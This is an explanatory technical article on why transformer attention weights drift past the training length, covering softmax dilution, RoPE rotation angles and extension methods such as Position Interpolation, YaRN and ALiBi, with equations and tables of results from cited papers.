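# How and why attention weights drift when a language model reads past its training length

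## How a transformer turns positions into attention weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, attention assigns shares to that token and the ones before it, and these shares determine how much each one contributes to the next step of the computation.

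Developers train a model on inputs up to some maximum size, its training length. The finished model can still process longer inputs, but quality then tends to fall, sometimes abruptly. LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, has a training length of 2,048 tokens. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured its perplexity on a set of books in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 7 matches the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. It was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, about what an untrained network produces. The model fails even when the text it needs is nearby, such as when a question at position 3,000 depends on evidence at position 2,900.

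Gaps of 100 tokens are routine in training, so the extra length must disturb how the model spreads attention over text it could otherwise use. Attention drift is, roughly, the difference between a model's attention at a given length and a stated reference.

### Queries, keys and weights

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the attending token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, and the values hold the content it passes on. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 heads, so each query and key has 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers.

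For a query at position $t$ and a key at position $j$, the attention logit $s_{t,j}$ is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the square root of their size $d$. The softmax function then turns the logits into attention weights:

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} e^{s_{t,i}}}$$

The head's output at position $t$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum in the softmax denominator stops at $t$ because the causal mask sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax converts to a weight of zero. The mask prevents the model from using the next token while it learns to predict it.

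The attention weights for each query position form one row of a triangular matrix, and each head in each layer has its own matrix. The small models that Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained for *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* have 16 layers of 16 heads, which makes 256 matrices for a single input. Any single number for a model's "attention" is therefore an average. Researchers use "attention score" for both the logit and the weight, which behave very differently as inputs grow.

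Here is one row worked by hand, with vectors of size 4, a query of (1, 1, 1, 1) and four keys.

| Key | Dot product | Logit | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.534 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.072 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 |
| Sum | | | 13.83 | 1.000 |

The attention weights depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the weights unchanged, while a gap of 1 between two logits always makes the larger weight about 2.72 times the smaller.

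### Every row sums to one

Each weight is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials in its row, so the weights in a row add up to one. If the row above gains a fifth key with a logit of 1, the denominator rises to 16.54 and the first key's weight drops from 0.534 to 0.447, although its own logit is unchanged.

The average weight in row $t$ is therefore exactly $1/t$. In LLaMA 7B, it is about 0.00098 in row 1,024, 0.00049 in row 2,048 and 0.00024 in row 4,096. The average halves past the training length just as it does between rows 1,024 and 2,048 of every full-length training example. So a plot of attention weights that grows paler toward the bottom is not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

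The average says nothing about how a row shares out its total, though. One key could take everything at any length. The usual measure of spread is attention entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{t,j} \ln a_{t,j}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one key has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln t$, when all keys have equal weight. The four-key row has an entropy of 1.16 nats against a maximum of 1.39. The maximum rises by 0.69 nats each time the query position doubles, even within the training length, so a rise in entropy means little without a comparison.

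The measured change in attention weights depends on which matrices are compared. Hu and colleagues cut their passages so that each shorter input is the tail end of the longer one, then compare the same final 16 tokens at 8K (8,192 tokens, the training length) and at greater lengths. The text near the query stays fixed, but the longer row has more keys. Because each row sums to 1, its average weight is lower, and the measured change includes this drop along with any other effects of length. *A Training-Free Length Extrapolation Approach for LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two matrices of the same size, computed on the same input. Row $t$ averages $1/t$ in both, so the comparison measures only differences in how the weight is distributed, relative to a matrix that the researchers chose to treat as correct.

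Because each row of attention weights sums to one, a head must give out a full unit of attention even when it has nothing useful to retrieve, which is often. In trained models, a sink token, usually the first in the input, takes a large share of this attention though it carries little meaning. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, examined three model families and found that most query–key dot products are negative, while the first token's key is unusually short, so its product with every query is close to zero and therefore higher than most. If 999 keys have a logit of −8 and the sink has 0, the sink takes 75% of the weight. That row has an entropy of 2.3 nats against a possible 6.9, so low entropy alone does not show that a head has found anything. When the head does find a relevant key, that key's weight comes mostly out of the sink's share.

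### How position enters the logit

The computation so far doesn't depend on word order. If the second and third keys in the worked row trade places, along with their values, their weights trade places too and the output stays the same. Transformers therefore need a source of positional information, and most current language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced.

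RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates the pair numbered $j$, counting from zero, by an angle proportional to the token's position: $m\theta_j$ at position $m$, where $\theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$. Rotation changes the direction of a pair but not its length. Since the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$ each turn by their own angle, their dot product retains only the difference:

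$$q_m \cdot k_n = \sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} \big[ A_j \cos((m-n)\theta_j) + B_j \sin((m-n)\theta_j) \big]$$

Here $A_j = q_{2j}k_{2j} + q_{2j+1}k_{2j+1}$ and $B_j = q_{2j}k_{2j+1} - q_{2j+1}k_{2j}$, both computed from the query and key vectors before rotation. The logit therefore depends only on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. In LLaMA 7B, with 64 pairs per head, the fastest completes a turn about every 6 tokens. The slowest takes roughly 54,400 tokens, so it turns less than 14 degrees over the training length of 2,048 tokens, and any longer input rotates it to angles that never occurred in training.

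A distance bias is a simpler device, a number added to the logit that depends only on how far back the key is. The survey *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the T5 model's version, which groups distances into buckets and learns one number for each. The buckets widen with distance, so 7 and 8 tokens back share a number, as do 9 to 12, and every distance past a set maximum falls in the last bucket. ALiBi instead subtracts a fixed, unlearned amount for each token of distance. With a slope of 0.01, a key 100 tokens back has 1 subtracted from its logit, so its weight relative to a key at distance zero is about 37% of what it would be without the bias.

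*HoPE* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2024) keeps RoPE's rotation only for pairs that complete a full turn within the training length. By that rule, LLaMA 7B would rotate 41 of its 64 pairs, and the other 23 would contribute to the logit through content alone, regardless of distance.

NoPE, finally, uses no explicit position encoding. The causal mask still provides positional information. Row $t$ has exactly $t$ keys, so a head that spreads its weight evenly gives the first token a share of $1/t$, from which later layers can compute $t$. Hu and colleagues recovered absolute position from the internal vectors of their NoPE models.

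### Methods for going past the training length

An extension method is any change that lets a model handle inputs longer than its training length. The examples below extend LLaMA 7B's context length from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, a scale factor $s$ of 4.

Position Interpolation, proposed by Chen, Wong and colleagues, multiplies every position by 2,048/8,192 before the rotation, so position 8,000 becomes 2,000 and neighbouring tokens sit a quarter of a position apart. Every rotary pair therefore turns at a quarter of its original speed, including the fast pairs that distinguish adjacent words. The method is normally combined with brief further training, but perplexity at this scale was already under 20 without it.

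NTK-aware scaling, named after neural tangent kernel theory, spreads the slowdown unevenly across the pairs. It replaces the 10,000 in RoPE's formula with a larger base, about 40,900 in this example, which leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest by a factor of exactly 4. Dynamic NTK scaling applies no slowdown until the input passes the training length, then recomputes the factor as the input grows. Both methods began as forum posts by pseudonymous developers, and *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) later described them along with a new method.

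That method, YaRN, sorts the pairs by how many turns they complete within the training length. With the settings recommended for LLaMA, pairs with more than 32 turns keep their speed, those with fewer than one slow down by the full factor $s$, and the rest slow down by a smaller factor. YaRN also multiplies the logits by a constant, about 1.30 when $s$ is 4, which widens the gaps between them and sharpens every row.

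SelfExtend leaves the rotation speeds alone and reuses trained positions. Keys inside a window near the query keep their normal positions. For keys further back, the method divides positions by a group size and drops the remainder. With groups of two, positions 0 to 7 become 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Jin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Maybe LongLM*, merge the two sets of logits before the softmax, so all the keys in a row share one normalizing total.

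ChunkLlama, from *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024), splits the input into chunks shorter than the training length and restarts position numbering in each. Attention within a chunk works as in training. Attention between chunks uses coarser positions, with a special case for adjacent chunks that preserves local order.

GALI interpolates attention logits directly. It keeps the original positions for the part of the input that fits the training length and gives later chunks only as many fractional positions as they need. For a distance of 7.4, it goes four tenths of the way from the logit at distance 7 to the logit at distance 8, then adds random noise that grows with distance to imitate RoPE's oscillation.

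These methods change how the logits depend on position. None of them removes keys from a row, and only YaRN adds a correction for the row's growing length.

### Two meanings of drift

An unmodified model uses the same parameters and attention formula past its training length as it did in training, so any drift in its attention weights comes from the input being too long.

Extension methods deliberately alter the logits, sometimes at every length, so drift measures how far the altered model's attention departs from a reference. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, compared averaged attention distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. At 2,048 tokens, Position Interpolation scored 1.29 against unmodified LLaMA-2, while NTK-aware scaling and YaRN scored 0.06 and 0.05. This input was within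 LLaMA-2's training length, so the 1.29 is due entirely to the method.

At 8,192 tokens the reference was instead LLaMA-3, which was trained on longer inputs. This time the unmodified LLaMA-2 was furthest from the reference, at 2.57, followed by Position Interpolation at 2.29, YaRN at 1.72 and NTK-aware scaling at 1.68. Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 1 even in bits, so these figures must include a scaling factor and only their order is informative. Because LLaMA-3 is a different network, even a perfect extension of LLaMA-2 would not score zero.

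Hu and colleagues consider two possible causes of the drift in an unmodified model. The first is the larger number of keys, because every row past the training length divides a total attention of 1 among more tokens than any row did in training. The second is unfamiliar positions, because some keys lie at distances, and some rotary pairs at angles, for which the model has learned nothing. In LLaMA 7B, both begin at token 2,049, which has 2,049 keys and is the first to sit 2,048 places from another token, so an experiment that only lengthens the input cannot separate their effects. Changing the position encoding can help. A T5-style bias gives even the most distant key a value that the model learned in training, so only the number of keys is new.

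## Theory: attention spreads out as the number of keys grows

The sink token in the earlier example took 75% of its row because its logit was 8 above those of 999 other keys. Suppose the lead stays at 8 while the row gets longer. The leading key contributes $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ to the softmax denominator for every 1 that another key contributes, so in a row of $n$ keys its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + n - 1}$$

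The leading key's weight is about 0.42 at 4,096 keys and 0.08 at 32,768, although the key and the query are the same in both rows. Its lead would have to grow by $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ to bring the weight back to 0.42 in the longer row.

When one key scores 8 above the other $n-1$ keys, which all score the same, its odds are $e^8/(n-1)$, meaning its weight divided by the total weight of the others. Doubling the number of other keys halves these odds, which has the same effect as lowering the lead from 8 to about 7.31. *SharpDraft* (2026), a paper on generating text faster with a small helper model, derives the same rule for any group of top-scoring keys. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the 32 highest-weighted keys get a smaller share of attention as the text gets longer.

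### The bound

The example gives all the other keys the same logit. A general result needs only a limit on how large logits can be. If every logit in row $t$ lies between $-B$ and $B$, every exponential lies between $e^{-B}$ and $e^{B}$, and the denominator, a sum of $t$ exponentials, lies between $te^{-B}$ and $te^{B}$. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, and the smallest by the largest, gives

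$$\frac{e^{-2B}}{t} \;\le\; a_{t,j} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2B}}{t}$$

The $L$ most recent keys therefore receive at most $Le^{2B}/t$ of the attention in total, which goes to zero as $t$ grows. Lian (2026), in *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention*, calls this dilution. The weights depend only on differences between logits, so $2B$ can be replaced by the row's spread, its largest logit minus its smallest.

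The bound would be useless if logits could grow without limit as the input gets longer. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that they can't. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set. Attention outputs are weighted averages, which stay within the range of the values averaged, and the other layers are continuous functions, which keep bounded inputs bounded. The vectors at every layer, and the logits computed from them, therefore stay within fixed limits however long the input is. Lian reaches the same conclusion from the normalization step that most transformers apply before attention, which limits the magnitude of every query and key.

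Gu (2026), in *Long Context, Less Focus*, replaces the bound on logits with probabilistic assumptions. A text is assumed to contain a fixed number of relevant tokens and a growing number of irrelevant ones. The relevant logits are drawn independently from one distribution and the irrelevant logits from another, and the exponentials of both have finite means. The softmax denominator then grows in proportion to $n$ while the relevant keys' contribution to it does not, so their combined weight falls as $1/n$, even if relevant tokens have higher logits on average. Because of the causal mask, only text before the query counts.

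Gu offers this as the reason models do worse on long inputs, but the argument linking attention weights to answers is weak because it assumes that a model's prediction depends on the context only through the output of a single attention operation. A real model has many layers and heads, and early layers can gather information for later ones. Accuracy on Gu's own benchmark also falls much more slowly than $1/n$. On five-way multiple-choice questions about a user's preferences, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70% with about 1,000 tokens of context and 52% with 128,000. Under the theorem, attention on the relevant tokens would fall about 128-fold over that range.

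### Why RoPE cannot prevent it

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. RoPE's rotations don't change those lengths, so the same bound $B$ applies at every distance. A rotation can lower a distant key's logit only to the bottom of the permitted range, and the logit doesn't stay there as distance grows, because the cosines in RoPE's formula oscillate. Attention also spreads out with NoPE and with a T5-style bias, which stops changing beyond its maximum distance.

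Godavarti (2026), in *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?*, turned this into a lower limit on far mass. Take $K$ nearby keys and $M$ distant ones. The nearby keys do best when all of their logits sit at $B$ and all the distant ones at $-B$, and even then

$$\text{far mass} \;\ge\; \frac{M}{M + K e^{2B}}$$

which approaches 1 as $M$ grows. This holds for any rotation, including the kind that Godavarti studied, in which each token adds its own turn to a running total. After enough tokens the total angle is effectively random, so a distant key's dot product with the query tends to be close to zero while nearby keys stay aligned. That gives nearby keys a lead, but a lead of fixed size over a growing number of keys.

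### Biases that keep falling with distance

Avoiding dilution requires logits that can fall without limit as keys get further away, as ALiBi's do. If all keys match the query equally well and the slope is $m$, a key at distance $d$ contributes $e^{-md}$ to the denominator. The sum of these contributions stays below a fixed bound however many keys there are, so extra distant keys barely change the row.

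A logarithmic bias, $-c\log(1+d)$, falls more slowly with distance than ALiBi's linear bias and gives a key at distance $d$ a contribution of $(1+d)^{-c}$. The sum $1 + 2^{-c} + 3^{-c} + \dots$ is finite only if $c > 1$. Lian classifies encodings by this test. ALiBi keeps far mass bounded, meaning below some constant smaller than one at every length. RoPE dilutes attention for all parameter values, and a logarithmic bias keeps far mass bounded only if $c > 1$.

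The table uses these formulas to show the share of attention that stays on the 512 most recent keys when all keys match the query equally well.

| Position term | 4,096 keys | 16,384 keys | Limit as keys grow | Lian's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0 | dilutes |
| Log bias, $c = 0.5$ | 34.6% | 17.2% | 0 | dilutes |
| Log bias, $c = 1$ | 76.6% | 66.3% | 0 | dilutes |
| Log bias, $c = 1.001$ | 76.7% | 66.4% | 0.7% | bounded |
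| Log bias, $c = 1.5$ | 97.8% | 97.2% | 96.6% | bounded |
| ALiBi, slope 0.01 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | bounded |

The rows for $c = 1$ and $c = 1.001$ fall in different classes but are almost identical at practical lengths. At a distance of 16,384 tokens, the extra 0.001 in the exponent lowers a key's contribution by only 1%. With $c = 1.001$ the full sum converges to about 1,000, but its first 16,384 terms add up to only 10.2. Lian shows that an exponent of $1+\delta$ behaves like an exponent of 1 up to lengths of order $e^{1/\delta}$, here a 435-digit number. The far mass is bounded in the limit, but the bound is 99.3%. This similarity matters in practice because many heads in Lian's trained models ended up with exponents just above 1 when training forced them to stay above it.

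Differences in content can raise or lower these shares by a factor of up to $e^{2B}$. Keeping the far mass low also makes it harder to attend to a distant key that matters. With a slope of 0.01, ALiBi subtracts 20 from the logit of a key 2,000 tokens back, so that key needs a content logit about 20 higher to match a key beside the query. Lian states that the classification covers where attention goes and guarantees nothing about loss or retrieval.

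Lian's own operator instead lowers the logits of keys that have already received a lot of attention from earlier queries. This slows dilution but doesn't stop it. At an intermediate setting, a fixed window's share of attention falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ instead of $1/t$.

### Making the logits grow with length

The other fix is to multiply every logit by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the row's length. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, proposed it for the toy task of telling whether a string's first symbol is a 1, and proved that a transformer with scaled logits can do this with arbitrarily small error. In their machine translation experiments, scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer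 ones.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, gives each head a learned constant $s$ and multiplies its logits by $s \ln n$. Since $e^{(\ln n)x} = n^x$, the weights become

$$a_j = \frac{n^{s z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} n^{s z_i}}$$

where $z_j$ is the logit before scaling. If one key leads $n-1$ equal keys by $\Delta$, its odds are now $n^{s\Delta}/(n-1)$, or roughly $n^{s\Delta - 1}$. A lead larger than $1/s$ wins nearly all the attention as the row grows, and a smaller lead loses it. A lead of fixed size can therefore hold at any length. The bounded-logit theorem no longer applies, because the scaled logits' limit $B$ itself grows with $\ln n$.

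Nakanishi found the logarithm by experiment. A model with 162 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, learned a separate multiplier for each row length $n$, and the learned values were nearly linear in $\ln n$.

One factor doesn't fit every row, though. Early Qwen models multiply logits by $\ln n / \ln n_{\text{train}}$ once the input passes the training length. For a training length of 4,096, that factor is 1.25 at 32,768 tokens, and it does the following to a key that leads all the others by 4, 8 or 12:

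| Lead | Weight at 4,096 | At 32,768, unscaled | At 32,768, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.421 | 0.083 | 0.402 |
| 12 | 0.975 | 0.832 | 0.990 |

Scaling nearly restores the row with a lead of 8. It leaves the key with the weaker lead well below its training weight and gives the key with the stronger lead more weight than it had in training. *AdaRoPE* (2026) makes the related argument that heads differ too much for any single length-dependent factor to suit them all, and it sets the scaling separately for each head.

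Veličković and colleagues instead adjust the sharpness of each row according to its entropy. They tested this on a single attention head that had learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items and 53.8% of the time with 1,024. The adjustment raised accuracy at 1,024 items to only 57.7%. It multiplies a row's logits by a positive number, which never changes their order, so it can't help when a wrong key has the highest logit. Such errors become more likely as the number of items grows.

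*Scale-invariant Attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) multiplies each logit by one function of the key's distance $d$ and adds another, so that each range of distances, such as 100 to 1,000 tokens back or 1,000 to 10,000, receives similar total attention. The average weight therefore falls roughly as $1/d$, which is the borderline case $c = 1$ in Lian's scheme. The paper reports that models trained this way generalize to inputs at least 16 times their training length.

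Another approach is to reduce the number of keys in the softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find one document among a great many to the same spreading of attention. Alongside log scaling, it tests a step that scores whole documents first and includes only a shortlist in the softmax.

### How fast the logits should grow

The $\ln n$ rate depends on assumptions about the competing logits, and other assumptions lead to other rates. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified layer in which every pair of tokens has the same similarity $\rho$, so each token's similarity to itself exceeds its similarity to any other token by $1-\rho$. They multiplied the logits by $\gamma \ln n$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, attention is nearly uniform and the layer moves all tokens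 toward a single average. Above that value, each token attends only to itself, so the layer passes no information between tokens.

If the logits are instead independent draws from a normal distribution, the same paper finds that the multiplier only needs to grow as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, because the largest of $n$ draws already moves further above the average as $n$ rises. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats keys as random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Adding keys then brings other logits closer to the largest one, so the multiplier has to grow as $n^{2/(d-1)}$. With $d = 17$, a row eight times as long would need a multiplier about 1.30 times as large ($8^{1/8}$).

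Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, account for all of these rates with one count. For each gap $g$, let $N(g)$ be the number of keys whose logit is within $g$ of the highest, including the leader itself. A multiplier $\beta$ shrinks a key at gap $g$ to $e^{-\beta g}$ of the leader's weight, so it keeps $N(g)$ such keys from swamping the leader only if $\beta$ is at least about $\ln N(g)/g$. The critical multiplier is the largest value of that ratio over all gaps:

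$$\Lambda = \max_{g > 0} \frac{\ln N(g)}{g}$$

In the example with a lead of 8, the count jumps from 1 to $n$ at a gap of 8, so $\Lambda = \ln n / 8$. This is 1.04 at 4,096 keys and 1.30 at 32,768.

Real attention rows are less regular. Hayase and Karakida describe the growth as $(\ln n)^{\xi}$ and estimate $\xi$ from the logits of two models. In a GPT-style model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch with a separate learned multiplier for each row length, the logits gave $\xi$ between 0.52 and 0.69, and the learned multipliers gave 0.35 to 0.46. In Qwen-7B, at two and four times its training length, the logits gave 1.7 to 2.3, and exponents of 2.0 to 2.5 gave the best perplexity. YaRN's exponent is 2 because it scales both queries and keys.

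Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, an exponent of 0.5 raises the logits by 7%, an exponent of 1 by 15% and an exponent of 2 by 33%. The right rate evidently varies between models. With the theory, one can calculate the rate from a model's logits but can't yet predict it from the architecture or the training data. The Qwen result could also have another explanation, since a sharper softmax may improve perplexity by offsetting some other effect of length.

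### Whether dilution explains failure at ordinary lengths

The bounded-logit theorem describes a limit as the number of keys grows, and how soon it matters depends on the logit spread. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread by running about 4,000 tokens of code through two of Google's open Gemma models. In Gemma 2B, it averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads. In Gemma 7B, it averaged 5.82 and reached 32.74.

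Gemma 2B's average spread is 5.69, and $e^{5.69} \approx 296$. In a row of 16,384 keys, where the most recent 2,048 count as near, Godavarti's formula then guarantees only that the far keys get at least 2.3% of the attention. The theorem doesn't force the near keys below half the attention until the row passes about 600,000 tokens. For a head with a spread of 14.78, it allows a single key to keep 99% of the attention in the 16,384-key row. If all the logits were equal, the near keys would keep 12.5%. A failure at 16,000 tokens is compatible with the theorem but doesn't follow from it, and only measuring the logits can show where a given head falls between these extremes.

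Dilution is also gradual, but LLaMA 7B failed abruptly. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 keys reduces a leading key's lead by 0.69, no more than any doubling within the training length, yet the model's perplexity exploded over that range. Later layers might amplify a small loss of focus, but the softmax itself has no threshold at the training length.

Godavarti's experimental results are consistent with this. All the models were small transformers trained on 512-token stretches of web text, and the table gives their perplexity on longer stretches. "Accumulated rotation" is the scheme that keeps a running total of turns, which are random here.

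| Encoding | 512 tokens | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 23.5 | 223.9 | 905.2 |
| Accumulated rotation of queries and keys | 24.2 | 25.9 | 181.3 |
| Accumulated rotation of values as well | 24.2 | 22.6 | 38.5 |
| ALiBi | 23.9 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

At 65,536 tokens the results fit the theory of dilution. Perplexity rises for both accumulated-rotation models, whose logits are bounded, but stays flat for ALiBi, whose logits can fall without limit. Rotating the values too cuts perplexity from 181.3 to 38.5, because the contributions of distant keys then partly cancel. The rise in perplexity therefore depends on what distant keys add to the output as well as on how much attention they receive.

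At 4,096 tokens, however, every model has the same number of keys and only the RoPE model has collapsed. Dilution may still explain some of its disadvantage, since accumulated rotations lower the logits of distant keys and RoPE's rotations do not do so consistently. But with RoPE, every distance past 511 also produces a combination of angles that the model never saw in training. Accumulated rotations are already effectively random at distances well inside 512 tokens, so longer distances bring nothing new.

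## Theory: rotation angles the model never met in training

Fast rotary pairs complete many full rotations within the training length, while slow pairs cover only part of the circle and so reach new angles on longer inputs.

Pair $j$ takes $2\pi b^{2j/d}$ tokens to turn once, where $b$ is RoPE's base. A pair therefore completes a turn within the training length $L$ only if

$$j \le \frac{d}{2}\log_b\frac{L}{2\pi}$$

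Meta's Llama 3 8B has a base of 500,000, 64 pairs per head and a training length of 8,192 tokens. The right-hand side is therefore 34.98, so pairs 0 to 34 complete a turn within the training length and the other 29 do not. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) get the same count in *CoPE*.

| Pair | Tokens per turn | Angle at 8,192 | Cosine | Angle at 16,384 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8,219 | 359° | 1.00 | 718° | 1.00 |
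| 38 | 15,200 | 194° | −0.97 | 388° | 0.88 |
| 43 | 42,400 | 70° | 0.35 | 139° | −0.76 |
| 50 | 178,000 | 17° | 0.96 | 33° | 0.84 |
| 63 | 2,560,000 | 1.2° | 1.00 | 2.3° | 1.00 |

When a query and a key point the same way in pair 43, only the cosine term counts. At every distance in training, the pair raises the logit by at least 0.35 of its full strength. The cosine reaches zero at a distance of about 10,600 tokens, and at 16,384 the pair lowers the logit by 0.76 of its full strength for the same two tokens. If the query and key point in different directions, the sign changes at some other distance, but the angles from 70° to 139° are still absent from training.

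The count of 29 overstates the problem, though. Pair 35 covers nearly the whole circle in training, and pair 63 turns only about one more degree when the input doubles. Only four pairs, 42 to 45, reach a negative cosine for the first time between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. *Beyond Real* (2025) attributes poor extrapolation to such first negative values, and adds a second attention term with the cosine's sign reversed so that both signs occur in training.

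### Which pairs a model relies on

A new angle matters only if its pair contributes to the logit. That contribution can't exceed the length of the pair's two numbers in the query times the length of its two numbers in the key, so a pair with a small product can't move the logit much. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reported that the large lengths concentrate in narrow bands among the slow pairs. It attributed this to heads matching content there, because slow pairs change least with distance. It also argued that such bands can't stay reliable over long contexts.

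Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found the band in all five open models they tested on 4,096-token stretches of Wikipedia. For each token they identified the pair with the greatest length, then took the pair that was longest most often across the text and averaged its number over all heads and layers. In Llama 3 8B the average was 43.4, close to the pair worked through above. Further training on longer inputs barely moved the band, which is at 40.5 in Llama 3.1, a model Meta extended to about 131,000 tokens. In a small model that Oka and colleagues trained themselves, the band was missing after the first pass through the data, present by the sixth, and stayed in place for the remaining 199 passes.

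To see whether models use the pairs slower than the band, they stopped those pairs from rotating, without any retraining, and measured perplexity.

| Model | Band | All pairs rotate | Slowest 10% stopped | Slowest 25% stopped | Slowest 50% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.4 of 64 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.5 of 64 | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 116.7 of 128 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 |
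| Qwen3-8B | 51.0 of 64 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 |
| Phi-3 Small | 36.7 of 64 | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 |

In Llama 3, stopping pairs 48 to 63 does no harm, but stopping pairs 32 to 63, which include the band, breaks the model. Llama 2 and Gemma also break once the stopped pairs extend well past the band. Phi-3 breaks far earlier than the pattern predicts. Oka and colleagues attribute this to its block-sparse attention, which removes many of the links between distant tokens and may leave the model more dependent on its slow pairs. Qwen3 departs from the pattern in the other direction, since it is barely affected when the stopped pairs include its band.

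None of these inputs exceeded the models' training lengths. The test shows that most of these models can do without rotation in their slowest pairs at those lengths, but it doesn't show how the same pairs behave on longer inputs.

### Predicting where the band falls

Oka and colleagues suppose that training favours the pair whose cosine varies most over the training length. If positions are spread evenly from 0 to $L$, a pair that turns by $x$ radians over that range has variance

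$$V(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sin 2x}{4x} - \left(\frac{\sin x}{x}\right)^2$$

A very slow pair hardly moves, so its variance is near 0, and for a very fast one the variance settles at 0.5. The maximum, 0.54, comes at $x \approx 3.66$, or about 210° over the whole training length. Solving for the pair gives

$$j^\star = \frac{d}{2}\log_b\frac{L}{3.66}$$

| Model | Training length | Base | Predicted pair | Observed band |
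|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 8K | 10,000 | 107 | 116.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4K | 10,000 | 49 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40K | 1,000,000 | 43 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8K | 500,000 | 38 | 43.4 |
| Phi-3 Small | 8K | 1,000,000 | 36 | 36.7 |
| Small model | 512 | 10,000 | 34 | 30.1 |
| Small model | 2,048 | 10,000 | 44 | 52.1 |
| Small model | 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 29 | 11.6 |

A small gap in pair number can be a large gap in rotation speed, because pair numbers are a logarithmic scale. Oka and colleagues describe the remaining gap in the predictions for the five large models as a constant factor of about 1.1, but in Llama 3 the gap of five pairs is a factor of 2.8 in speed. Over the training length, pair 38 turns 194° and pair 43 only 70°. On a longer input, pair 38 turns back toward its starting angle while pair 43 moves further from its own.

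The last three rows apply the formula to small models from the same paper. The paper compares predictions with observations only for small models whose base equals the training length. For these it lists a prediction of 59 and observed bands near 60.5, but the printed formula gives 51 to 53. The formula is far off when the base is very large. In the last row's model, the observed band is a pair that completes more than 25 turns within the training length. With a base of 10,000, the band moves toward slower pairs as the training length grows (30.1, 46.1 and 52.1 at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens), but with a base of 500,000 it stays between 16 and 19.

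### Performance within and beyond the training length

Oka and colleagues then set the base equal to the training length. When both are 512, even the slowest pair turns 63° in training, compared with 3° for a base of 10,000. The table shows perplexity for small models trained at length 512 and for an ALiBi model from the same set-up.

| Base in training | Base in use | 512 tokens | 1,512 | 3,512 | 15,512 |
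|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 19.58 | 21.19 | 27.42 | 84.75 |
| 512 | 3,512 | 21.28 | 20.27 | 23.00 | 66.10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 19.39 | 43.63 | over 100 | over 100 |
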